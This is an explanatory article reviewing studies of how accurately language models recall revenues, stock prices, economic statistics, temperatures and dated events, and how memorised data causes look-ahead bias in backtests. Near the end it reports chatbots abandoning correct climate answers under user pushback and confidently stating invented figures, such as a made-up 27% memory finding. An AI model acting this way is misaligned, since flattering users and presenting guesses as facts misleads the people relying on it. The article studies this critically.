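p / (1 − p) is the odds of a right answer. For Llama-3-70B, β was 1.0091, so the odds were e^1.0091 ≈ 2.7 times as high for a company worth ten times as much. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being right about a company worth $1 billion, which is odds of 0.25. For a company worth $10 billion, the odds are about 0.69, or a 41% chance, and for one worth $100 billion, the chance is about 65%. The effect was slightly weaker for GPT-4o, with the odds rising by a factor of 2.5.

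Models were also more often right about companies with more Robinhood shareholders, more attention from professional investors, more downloads of their filings, and more readable reports. The researchers tested each of these separately, without controlling for company size. Large companies tend to get more attention, so we can't tell how much attention matters by itself.

More surprisingly, hallucinations were also more common for larger companies. For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold increase in market value multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2. Right and wrong answers can both become more common because the model is more likely to give a figure at all for a large company. In the example below, the first row is invented and the second is calculated from the study's coefficients.

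| Market value | Right | Wrong figure | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| $10 billion | 41% | 34% | 25% |

Someone who asks about the larger company is slightly more likely to get a wrong figure. But when the model gives a figure, it is right 55% of the time for the larger company and 40% for the smaller one. So "more hallucinations" doesn't mean that figures for large companies are less reliable.

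The study's yearly hallucination rates can also mislead because they are calculated as a share of failures, leaving out the right answers. In this example, the rate rises from 38% to 58%, although wrong figures rise only from 30% to 34% of all answers.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test outside finance. Llama-3-70B recalled Spanish football clubs' points totals more accurately for recent seasons and for clubs that finished near the top. The odds of a right answer were about 23 times higher for the first division than for the second.

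### Index levels and share prices

By contrast, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) concluded in *The Memorization Problem* that GPT-4o has memorized economic and financial data on a large scale. They asked it for the closing level of three US stock indices on each of 8,488 trading days from January 1990 to September 2023, just before its cutoff. The average error was 0.61% for the S&P 500, 0.53% for the Dow Jones and 1.80% for the Nasdaq Composite. For days after the cutoff, the errors were between 13% and 20%.

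An error of 0.61% is about as much as the S&P 500 moves on an ordinary day, so it is weak evidence of recall. Given the levels of the previous two days, GPT-4o had an error of 0.64% on days after its cutoff, which it can't have recalled. But the average for 1990–2023 combines periods with very different errors. In a variant of the test, the error was 0.67–1.39% for 1990–2008 and only 0.03–0.05% for 2009–2023. On an index level of 4,000, the error for the later period is one or two points, so the model often had the figure almost exactly for those years.

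GPT-4o also recalled economic statistics very accurately. From 1990 to the cutoff, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for unemployment, 0.04 for inflation and 0.15 for GDP growth. Its average error for the monthly change in US jobs rounded to zero over the last nine years before the cutoff.

These errors are much smaller than those Crane and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly because the measures differ. An average absolute error is never larger than the RMSE of the same answers. At least one of the GPT-4o tests also asked for GDP growth over a full year, which is smoother than annualized quarterly growth.

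The model recalled levels well, but not the changes between them. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked directly for the S&P 500's return in a given month, the model got the direction right 85% of the time. But its average error was 3.4 percentage points, no better than its 3.2-point error for months after the cutoff. A user who wants a percentage change would probably do better to ask for the two levels and calculate the change from them.

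Accuracy varied widely from share to share, even among very famous companies. The table shows the average error in GPT-4o's recall of month-end share prices for seven large technology companies, from 1990 or the company's first listing to September 2023.

| Company | Without context | With the previous two months' prices |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Amazon | 8.0% | 3.1% |
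| Tesla | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| Nvidia | 23.9% | 8.8% |
| Microsoft | 26.6% | 4.6% |
| Apple | 36.4% | 5.9% |

Apple's share price is widely written about, so a lack of coverage is unlikely to be why models find it hard to recall. The researchers suggest that older prices are less well represented in the training text, and Apple and Microsoft have the longest price histories here. Stock splits probably explain much of the rest. In August 2020, Apple replaced each of its shares with four new ones, and the price of a share fell by about three-quarters although the company was worth the same. Many databases divide the earlier prices by four to keep the series smooth. The training text may therefore contain two correct prices for the same share on the same day, one adjusted for the split and one not.

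The errors fit this explanation. GPT-4o's prices for Apple were 35% too low on average, so nearly all the large errors were underestimates. We would expect this if the model gave split-adjusted prices and the researchers scored them against the original ones. Meta, the only one of the seven with no split in this period, had the smallest error. Giving the model the previous months' prices, which show the convention, reduced Apple's error to 5.9%.

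The researchers also tested a broader sample, drawing 50 stocks a year from each of five company size groups. From 2014 to the cutoff, GPT-4o's average error was 3.2% for the largest companies and 15.2% for the smallest. Over the whole period from 1990, it gave no price for more than a third of the questions about the smallest companies. For questions about the last decade, it gave one over 98% of the time, though those prices were often well off.

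Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, also found that models recall prices well. They wrote 2,000 questions about US markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on 15 March 2022 ($229.73). On the price questions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 scored 85.37% on average.

That score counts an answer within 1% as a full point and one within 3% as half a point, so it isn't the share of right answers. It implies that at least 85% of the answers were within 3%, and that between 71% and 85% were within 1%. Stock splits could also affect this test. Nvidia split its shares ten for one in June 2024, so a newer model might well adjust the same price to $22.97 and earn no points.

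### Why the studies disagree

All three studies tested GPT-4o, and the first two used the same August 2024 version. Differences between models therefore can't explain why one study found large gaps in recall and the others found near-perfect memory.

| Study | Question | How it scored answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Yearly revenue of 17,621 companies, 1980–2022 | Right if within 10% | 6% right for 1995 and 54% for 2017 (Llama-3-70B) |
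| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Daily levels of three indices, 1990–2023 | Average error | 0.5–1.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Monthly share prices of the smallest companies, 2014–2023 | Average error | 15.2% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | Share prices, 2022–2023 | Full point within 1%, half within 3% | 85% of points (average of three models) |

Fame is probably the main reason. News outlets around the world report the S&P 500's level every day, while a small company's revenue may appear only in its own filings and a few databases. The example questions in *Profit Mirage* are about companies such as Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon and Apple. Its questions also cover only 18 months shortly before the models' cutoffs, whereas the revenue questions go back to 1980.

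Prices are easier to get nearly right than revenue. A share price usually stays within a few percent of the previous day's, so a model that roughly remembers that week's price will earn some credit. Revenue has one value a year, and at a growing company it can easily change by more than 10% between years. The tolerance doesn't explain the difference in scores, since the revenue test had the loosest tolerance and the lowest scores.

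The studies also treated missing answers differently. Shah and colleagues asked a plain question and counted an answer without a figure as a failure. When they checked 100 of GPT's answers about 2010 by hand, 15 had no figure. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told the model to "provide a precise answer" and left out refusals when they averaged the errors. Leaving them out makes GPT-4o's memory for small companies look better than it would if refusals counted as failures.

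The results are therefore compatible. GPT-4o could give the S&P 500's level almost exactly for most days in the 2010s but often could not recall what a small manufacturer earned in 1995. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may recall more.

### When good recall is a problem

A model that has memorized where the S&P 500 closed in 2015 helps someone looking up that figure. The same memory causes look-ahead bias when researchers run a backtest, which tests a model's forecasts on past dates, because the model can give a remembered outcome as its forecast.

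The bias can arise even if every document the researchers supply is from the right date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of an optimistic 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify it as good news, while one also trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis might classify it as bad news, because its weights connect US housing in 2007 with what followed.

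Look-ahead bias can make trading systems look far more profitable than they are. In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues ran five share-trading systems that use GPT-4o over six months of 2021, and again over six months of 2024, after the model's training cutoff. The market rose by about 13–14% in both periods, but the systems' returns were 50–72% lower in 2024.

In another test, the researchers altered the information the systems received, for example by removing major events or replacing real prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. We would expect this from a model that recalls the outcome, but also from a system that uses its inputs poorly for some other reason.

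*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of trading systems and found that model memory was relevant to 16. Of these, 11 reported nothing about it and none documented it fully. The reviewers chose the studies by hand, so these counts aren't an estimate for the whole field. They also point out that lower returns after a model's training cutoff don't by themselves prove that it had been relying on memory, because market conditions change too. The same caution applies to the *Profit Mirage* comparison, since two periods with similar overall gains may not be equally easy to trade in.

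### Telling a model to ignore what came later

The easiest precaution is to tell the model not to use anything it learned after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked for US GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They checked whether each answer correctly put growth above or below 2.5%.

When the instruction was only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98% of later ones. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. That sample of at most six quarters is too small to establish much, and in the same quarters the model was right every time about whether growth had risen or fallen. The index levels are better evidence that accuracy drops sharply after the real cutoff, because they cover almost 300 days.

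When the researchers repeated the instruction in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69% of the other 13. The repeated instruction changed the answers but not the model's weights, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell from the answers whether such an instruction worked. An accurate forecast could come from skill or from memory, and a poor one could come from a model that ignored later events or from one that imitated how a forecaster in 2010 might have been wrong.

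They present this as a proof that such forecasts carry no information about the model's real ability. The proof is sound if we assume nothing about how the model behaves. It doesn't show that every backtest is contaminated, and other researchers have found ways to detect contamination by making modest assumptions.

*Fake Date Tests*, by two economists at the Bank of Russia, changes only the date in the question. In one example, the first prompt includes an instruction to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002. It then gives today's date as 15 May 2005, lists the current interest rate, growth and inflation, and ends with a question about the interest rate a year later. The second prompt is identical except that it gives today's date as 15 February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, the change of date should not affect its answer.

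The economists did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, collecting 100 answers to each version. Three Chinese models from 2025 (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) all failed on interest rates, inflation and growth. Their answers under the real and fake dates differed most around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The interest rate stayed close to zero in 2010–2012, and the models nearly always forecast this under the real date but often forecast higher rates under the fake one.

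A model can fail here without using knowledge of the future. The prompt bans three years of history that a real forecaster in 2005 would have known, and Kimi-K2 often referred openly to events from those years. Models might also react to the year 2030 itself, though the economists checked a range of fake dates and found that this effect was usually much smaller.

A second version of the test moved the ban to the date of the forecast, and the models failed again. In one clear case of look-ahead bias, Qwen3 based an inflation forecast dated August 2008 partly on the sharp fall in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009.

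Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, compared backtests with real forecasts. From May 2024 to June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour to forecast US inflation, before the figures were known. They later asked the same model for a forecast as of each day from January 2019 to April 2024, telling it to use only information available on that day. They used the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily inflation estimates as a benchmark.

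| Period of the forecasts | GPT-4 Turbo's average squared error, relative to the Cleveland Fed's | Wrong about whether inflation rose or fell |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 – April 2023 (before the cutoff) | 2.2 times | 24% of months |
| May 2023 – April 2024 (after the cutoff) | 12.8 times | 67% |
| May 2024 – June 2025 (real forecasts) | 7.3 times | 54% |

The comparison with the Cleveland Fed is important because GPT-4 Turbo's own squared error was smallest in the last period, when inflation was much steadier and therefore easier for everyone to predict.

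Alam and colleagues also found what looks like a leak. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for forecasts as of May 2021, when inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in ten years, and in 17.5% of its answers it predicted that inflation a year later would be 8.6%. The actual rate for May 2022 was 8.53% in the revised data, but news reports at the time gave it as 8.6%. A researcher who asked only once would probably have missed the leak.

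Another test measures recall separately from forecasting, then checks whether recall improves the forecasts. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether its share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. When asked about that day without any mention of the loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

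Gao and colleagues added the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down" to measure how likely it was to give a definite answer. The total was well above zero for years before the model's cutoff and fell to almost zero right after it. They then had the model predict share prices from news headlines. Its predictions were better for the companies and dates where this measure of recall was high, and the advantage disappeared after the cutoff. The researchers had only one year of share-price data from after the cutoff, but the result is hard to explain just by the model being better at interpreting news about some companies than others. The test can detect look-ahead bias but doesn't remove it.

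### Which remedies work?

Removing names, dates and numbers from a text only partly prevents a model from recognizing its source. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed these details from the opening statements of companies' calls with investors. GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a statement stripped of its company name, dates, places and figures. It recognized the company in all of Apple's, Meta's and Microsoft's calls, and in 31% of those from small companies. It also identified the exact quarter of Apple's calls 93% of the time.

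Recognizing a company gives the model a way to draw on whatever it has memorized, though it doesn't mean the model knows what the shares did next, and a human analyst might also have recognized Apple. Short texts are safer because they make companies harder to identify. From a single masked headline, GPT-4o identified companies in the largest size group only 7.5% of the time, though that was still about five times the rate for guessing. But a single headline also gives the model less to base a forecast on.

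A newer idea is to suppress the later knowledge while the model generates its answer. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) trains two small models, one on the information to forget and one on the information to keep, and uses the difference between their outputs to adjust the large model's probabilities for each token. This takes far less computation than retraining the large model. But the large model's weights still contain the later information, so a researcher can't easily confirm that none of it affects the forecasts.

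Testing only on events after the cutoff removes the bias, and both *ChatMacro* and *The Memorization Problem* recommend it. But the researcher needs to know the real cutoff, and OpenAI has given both April and December 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo. There may also be too little data. Only four GDP figures come out each year, and 11% of the time, someone tossing a coin would be right about at least five quarters out of six. Daily share prices accumulate much faster, but they cover only the market conditions since the cutoff, and researchers have to wait for new data with each new model.

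The other remedy that works by design is to train models only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a series of twelve such models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Researchers can use them to test forecasts for past years, as long as the training documents are dated correctly.

The drawback is that these models are small. Each *DatedGPT* model has 1.3 billion parameters. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reached 4 billion, with results on common-sense reasoning and language comprehension close to those of Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of about the same size. That is still far smaller than the leading chatbots, so a poor forecast from one of these models doesn't show that a larger one would do badly without look-ahead bias.

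Small models can still put a lower limit on how much of a result is genuine. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) used a series called ChronoGPT-Instruct, which consistently failed to name future presidents or predict major events, as it should. The study compared how well these models and somewhat larger ordinary ones predicted share returns from news, and concluded that at least 54% of the ordinary models' predictive power remains without leakage. The other 46% could come from look-ahead bias or from the ordinary models being better at interpreting news.

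## How accurately do models recall temperatures and the details of dated events?

A good score on a temperature test may come from estimation as well as memory, because someone who has never read about a town's climate can still make a decent guess at its average temperature from its latitude. Tests about past events have a similar problem, since many yes-or-no questions have an answer that is likely from the start. By contrast, nobody can work out a company's 1995 revenue from general knowledge, so a model that gives the right figure has very probably memorized it.

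### Average July temperatures

Kuznetsov and colleagues laid a one-degree grid of 15,395 points over the world's land. For each point, they gave the model the coordinates and, where available, the nearest country, region and city, and asked for the average July temperature two meters above the ground from 1991 to 2020. The model had to reply with a single number, and if it didn't, they asked again up to three times. They compared the mean of ten answers with ERA5, a climate record that combines weather observations with a weather model to cover the whole globe, including places with no weather station.

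The typical error (RMSE) was roughly 3–6°C across the models tested, and 3.49°C for GPT-5. Each model's estimates were only about 1°C too warm or too cold on average, so the models were about right for the world as a whole but often several degrees off for a particular place.

The errors were much larger at high elevations. GPT-5's typical error was 1.93°C for land below 500 meters, but more than 11°C at most elevations above 2,500 meters. A small number of mountain points can therefore account for most of the overall error. If 5% of the points were off by 12°C, they would contribute about 60% of GPT-5's total squared error.

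The overall figure also gives too much weight to the far north. The researchers counted every grid point equally, but a point at 60° north represents only half as much land as one on the equator, because lines of longitude converge toward the poles. The models made some of their most persistent errors at high latitudes. Most people live in low-lying places far from the Arctic, so the error for a person's own town should usually be well below 3.49°C.

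### Memory or estimate?

Lowland central Europe averages about 20°C in July, and air cools by roughly 6.5°C for every kilometer of height. Anyone who knows these two facts can estimate about 10°C for an Alpine village at 1,500 meters. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that the models' answers followed the broad effects of latitude and terrain. We might expect an error of about 2°C in the lowlands from a model that has learned such patterns, whether or not it has memorized any local figures.

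The large errors in the mountains are harder to interpret. The prompt didn't state the elevation of the point, so the model had to infer it from the coordinates and the place names. The nearest city to a mountain point is often in a valley. If the city is 1,500 meters lower, its July temperature will be about 10°C higher than the point's, so a model could recall the city's figure perfectly and still get a very poor score. This probably explains some of the mountain errors, though the overall results don't show how many.

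Place names changed the average error by about 27% and affected the larger models most. This could be a sign of recall, because people writing about Denver's climate refer to the city by name much more often than by its coordinates. But a name also helps with estimation, since the model can infer from it that a place is on the coast or in the mountains.

Models may represent numbers in a way that suits estimation. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) found directions in models' hidden states that correspond to numeric properties. Shifting the hidden state along one of these directions changed the number in the model's answer. If temperature works the same way, a model could roughly estimate how hot or cold a little-known town is without having stored a figure for it.

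One way to separate memory from estimation is to compare a model's accuracy with that of a simple rule. For economic series, Qian and colleagues used the rule of repeating the previous month's value. For the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, the rule was to always answer "unchanged", which is correct in 78% of months. They calculated accuracy separately for increases, cuts and unchanged rates, then averaged the three, so a model that always answers "unchanged" scores 33%.

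For temperatures, the equivalent would be a formula based on latitude, elevation and distance from the sea. Only accuracy beyond that formula's would be evidence that a model remembers particular places. Until someone makes that comparison, the low errors are better evidence that GPT-5 has learned the general patterns of the world's climate than that it has memorized thousands of local averages.

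### The right amount of warming in the wrong places

Kuznetsov and colleagues' second test is a better guide to whether models know how temperatures have changed. They asked models how much the average July temperature at each point had changed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96°C of warming, very close to the 1.05°C in ERA5. The sample answer in the prompt was 1.8, so GPT-5 wasn't just copying it. But its map of the warming had almost no correlation with the real one.

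An invented example with three places shows how both results can be true:

| Place | Actual warming | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3°C | 1.0°C |
| B | 1.0°C | 0.8°C |
| C | 1.9°C | 1.0°C |
| Average | 1.1°C | 0.9°C |

The average answer is nearly right, but the answers don't help identify which place warmed most. A model can be this accurate just by taking the global warming of about one degree and varying it slightly from place to place.

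This is probably because models seldom recall values that rarely appear in text, and although the global figure and a city's usual July temperature appear often, the change at one location between two particular 25-year periods appears very rarely. Someone who asks how much summers have warmed in their own town will therefore probably get a believable answer of about 1°C, regardless of the actual change.

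A user is unlikely to get an accurate figure for warming by asking for the average temperature in each period and calculating the change, although this could work for GPT-4o's stock index levels. If the model's error were 1.93°C in each period and the two errors were unrelated, the typical error in the difference would be 1.93 × √2 ≈ 2.7°C, more than twice the average warming. The errors could partly cancel if they were similar in both periods, but the result would then depend on the model's estimate of warming in that place, which is what it gets wrong when asked directly.

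What models have learned about warming in general may also affect how they interpret historical documents. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) compared six models' ratings of 702 historical quotations about the weather with those of climate historians. The quotations were mostly in German and dated from 1500 to 2000, and the scale ran from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm). In every model, the ratings became warmer relative to the historians' as the texts became more recent, by between 0.13 and 0.34 points per century, but this trend explained only about 1–5% of the variation in the errors.

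Creanga and Dinu suggest that the models were applying a present-day assumption about warmth to older texts. When they removed explicit dates from the quotations for four of the models, the trend hardly changed. However, a single assumption applied to every text should make all the ratings too warm by a similar amount, but the ratings for texts from before 1800 were too cold on average. The models may still have been able to tell roughly how old a text was from its spelling and vocabulary, which the researchers didn't change. The experiment also tested how models read a text rather than how they recall a figure, so it is only indirect evidence of what a chatbot would say about the summer of 1783.

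### From the year to the exact day

A 30-year average temperature is easier to estimate because it smooths out the weather of particular days. A model can't work out the exact date of a news event from a general pattern, so tests of dates measure memory more directly.

Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected headlines about more than 8,000 events from 2018 to 2024. They put a date in front of each headline, as in "It is 13 April, 2022", and measured how probable the model found the whole text. They first tried different years and took the most probable one as the model's answer. If the year was right, they did the same for the month, and then for the day. The best model was Gemma-2 27B, an open model from Google:

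| Step | Right | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 55.2% | 14% |
| Month, if the year was right | 42.1% | 8% |
| Day, if the year and month were right | 9.0% | 3% |
| Full date | 2.1% | 0.04% |

The model was far better than chance at every step, but it got the full date right for only about one event in 50. Accepting the day before or after raised its score on the last step from 9.0% to 18.6%. The improvement is smaller than it looks because the looser rule also roughly triples the score for random guessing.

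These scores probably understate what a leading chatbot can recall now. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and the newest events were too recent for some of them. The method also measures how much probability a model assigns to a dated headline, which isn't quite the same as asking it when something happened. However, the version of Gemma-2 27B that Google trained to follow instructions, which is closer to a chatbot, got only 44.1% of the years right.

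Models' recall of events doesn't seem to depend much on how long ago they happened, at least over a decade or so, whereas models did much worse on older company revenue figures. *TiEBe* took its questions from news reports and other sources cited in Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events. The accuracy of the nine models tested was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022, then dropped for 2023–2025, around and after the models' cutoffs. Accuracy varied far more between countries than it did between 2015 and 2022. Average accuracy for the worst country was 41 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the gap was almost as large for events before 2023. GPT-4.1 did 14 points better than GPT-4o overall but only 2 points better on events before 2023, so most of its advantage came from having a later cutoff.

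### Yesterday's temperature, two years later

Some facts are both precise and tied to a single day, such as the highest temperature in Miami on 29 August 2023. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) included facts like this in a memory test in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, mainly measures how well models forecast the future, but the memory test used 100 past events from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on real-world events. All the bets had closed before October 2023, earlier than the models' cutoffs.

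The prompt listed the possible outcomes and asked whether the model actually remembered the event. If it did, it had to give the outcome and at least two supporting details. If it didn't, it had to say so and not make anything up.

The models did best on entertainment. They remembered few weather and political events, and often gave the wrong outcome for those they claimed to remember. The political questions were unusually hard because regulators restricted election betting on Kalshi in 2023, and many of the questions were instead about figures that changed daily, such as President Biden's approval rating on 30 August according to the polling site 538. A model that knows Miami's climate can guess about 90°F for a day in late August and will rarely be far off, but it can't settle a bet on the exact temperature that way.

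The models also differed in how often they answered that they recalled an event. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, was right about every economic and political event it answered that it recalled. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that they recognized events in every category, but almost all their recollections of weather and political events were false. The test covered only 100 events across several categories, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the differences between the models are large.

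Yang and colleagues conclude that models' recall of events is "approximate, not precise". Their example is a question about which song was number one on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, on 13 July 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" and the song it had replaced, but based its answer on the chart dated 15 July. The researchers count this as a failure to match the date to the right chart. This seems harsh, because Billboard publishes each weekly chart a few days before its printed date. The chart dated 15 July was already out on 13 July, so the model may have had the details right.

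### Right outcome, wrong detail

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) gives a clearer example. A model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai won best actress in a drama at the 76th Emmy Awards, but it dated the ceremony to 22 September, a week after the actual date of 15 September.

The researchers tested four leading models from 2026 on 1,300 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, another betting site. All the questions had been settled in 2023 or 2024. The prompt was nearly the same as in Prophet Arena. They scored each memory on a scale they call the Recall Fidelity Score:

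- 0 if the model remembered the wrong outcome
- 0.5 if the outcome was right but the supporting details contained clear errors
- 1 if the outcome was right and the details were consistent with the facts

The table leaves out political questions, which are missing from the study's detailed results. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Average score when it recalled an outcome | Recalled no outcome | Average score if those count as 0 |
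|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 26% | about 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.91 | 32% | about 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.89 | 33% | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 21% | about 0.7 |

When these models said they remembered an event, they were usually right, and much more often than the weakest models in Prophet Arena. But the questions were different. The "climate" category, for example, included whether a volcano would erupt in Iceland by a certain date and whether SpaceX would catch a rocket booster with its launch tower, which are both easier to remember than the temperature in Miami on a particular Tuesday. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers took the first suitable questions that Polymarket's system returned.

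Yes-or-no questions also make it easier to get the outcome right without remembering it. The study's figures imply that about 70% of the questions had the same answer, presumably "no". A model could therefore do fairly well by answering as if nothing dramatic had happened, much as it could by answering "unchanged" to every question about interest rates. The supporting details help show whether the model remembers the event.

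However, the check on those details was lenient. The researchers had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, do it using web search. They told the model to flag a date only if it was wrong by months or years, to accept figures within about 10%, and to assume a claim was correct when in doubt. Under these rules, the Emmy answer would probably get a full point despite the wrong date. The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that the models knew roughly what had happened, but weak evidence about whether a user could rely on an exact date or number in the same answer.

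Bhaskara and colleagues also examined whether poor recall accompanies poor predictions. For each question, they found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well the model remembered them. They measured its prediction error as the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25, and the four models averaged about 0.10 on the past questions.

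False memories were the strongest warning sign. The error was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten similar questions on which the model had a false memory, rather than the right outcome with some wrong details. It was only about 0.007 higher for each one that the model didn't remember at all. The researchers call the false memories "confident-wrong", which is slightly misleading because the models claimed to remember these events but gave less extreme probabilities than for events they remembered correctly.

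The researchers acknowledge that these results are observational. They didn't change what a model remembered and then see whether its predictions got worse. If the training text contained little about a subject, that alone could cause both false memories and bad predictions.

The main analysis of recall and prediction error also used events from before the models' cutoffs, so a model that remembered similar events well may have remembered the answer rather than predicted it. Questions that were still open had no outcomes yet, so the researchers measured how far each prediction was from the betting market's price. Better recall of similar events was associated with smaller gaps on two measures, but a third showed no clear relationship.

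Models predicted outcomes about equally well whether their memories of similar events were fully correct or had the right outcome with some details wrong. A wrong date for the Emmys would mislead someone who asks when the ceremony was, but there is no sign here that such mistakes make a model worse at predicting the next winner.

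## Can a user tell a remembered number from a guess?

A wrong date for the Emmys looks just like a right one. A careful user might still look for clues, some of which are much better evidence than others: how sure the answer sounds, how precise the figure is, whether the chatbot gives the same figure when asked again, and whether it ever admits that it doesn't know.

### How sure the answer sounds

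The probabilities a model internally assigns to possible answers are a measure of its confidence. If they are well calibrated, answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces a way for people to rate the reliability of a model's answers, cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

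Chatbot users see phrases such as "approximately" or "I'm certain" instead of these probabilities. The model generates these phrases like any other text, and they depend partly on how the developer trained it. According to Mohsin and colleagues, the people who rate answers for this training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training can therefore reward a confident guess more than the answer "I don't know".

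Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't reliably prevent guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know". In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Decimal places

The number of decimal places in an answer often depends on what the user asked for, so a precise figure may be a guess even though it looks as if someone measured it or looked it up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, gives the example of a question about how much heat a short ton of coal coke produces, in millions of British thermal units, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. The paper's example of a wrong answer, 28.0, is equally precise but 13% too high. A rounded answer of 25 would have been much closer.

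In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper, and the summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, a qualitative study of poetry workshops that didn't measure memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth (2026) writes in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that a number like this "makes a sentence feel checked". This is one anecdote, but it shows how an exact figure can make an unsupported claim more believable.

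### Asking again

A better test, as the three birthdays suggest, is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the model was probably guessing.

Agreement is harder to interpret, because guesses match more often when fewer answers are plausible. If a model picked birthdays completely at random, three answers would all match only about once in 133,000 attempts. If it had narrowed an unemployment rate down to five equally likely values, three guesses would match one time in 25, and two guesses one time in five. Three matching birthdays are therefore much stronger evidence against random guessing than two matching unemployment rates.

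A model can also give the same wrong number every time if it assigns that number a very high probability, perhaps because the number appears far more often in the training text than the right one. If nearly every article about September 1994 gives the seasonally adjusted unemployment rate of 5.9%, a model may well answer 5.9% even when the user asks for the unadjusted rate. If it gives that answer a probability of 90%, a user who asks three times has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of getting 5.9% each time. Getting the same answer repeatedly suggests that the model gives it a high probability, but the answer may still be wrong.

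Software that looks for hallucinations has the same weakness. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) reports that checks based on a model's confidence often miss errors the model is confident about, and that checks based on repeated answers struggle with subtle factual errors. A figure for the wrong month is one such error.

Comparing several chatbots can help a user spot a guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three titles were wrong, and the correct year was 2001. But different companies train their models on much of the same web text, so agreement between chatbots isn't independent confirmation.

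### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested consistency over a longer period. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Full Fact found that many of the answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented outdated information as current or did not reflect a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These answers were overconfident as well as inaccurate, because they left out the caveat that would have warned the user. Only a handful of cases showed clear inconsistency,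 including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

The overall findings don't separate answers from memory and answers from a web search, so they don't measure recall. An outdated figure can come from old training text or from an old web page.

In an earlier trial, Full Fact sent questions to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models through the companies' developer interfaces, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some of the models gave corrected answers days later, often citing Full Fact. Frozen weights can't contain an article published that week, so those models were almost certainly searching the web. When a chatbot can search, a different answer to a repeated question may just mean that it found a better page.

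### "Are you sure?"

Users can also challenge an answer to see whether the chatbot sticks to it, though backing down doesn't show that the first answer was wrong. In a study by UNESCO and University College London, researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 models abandoned some of those answers, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026).

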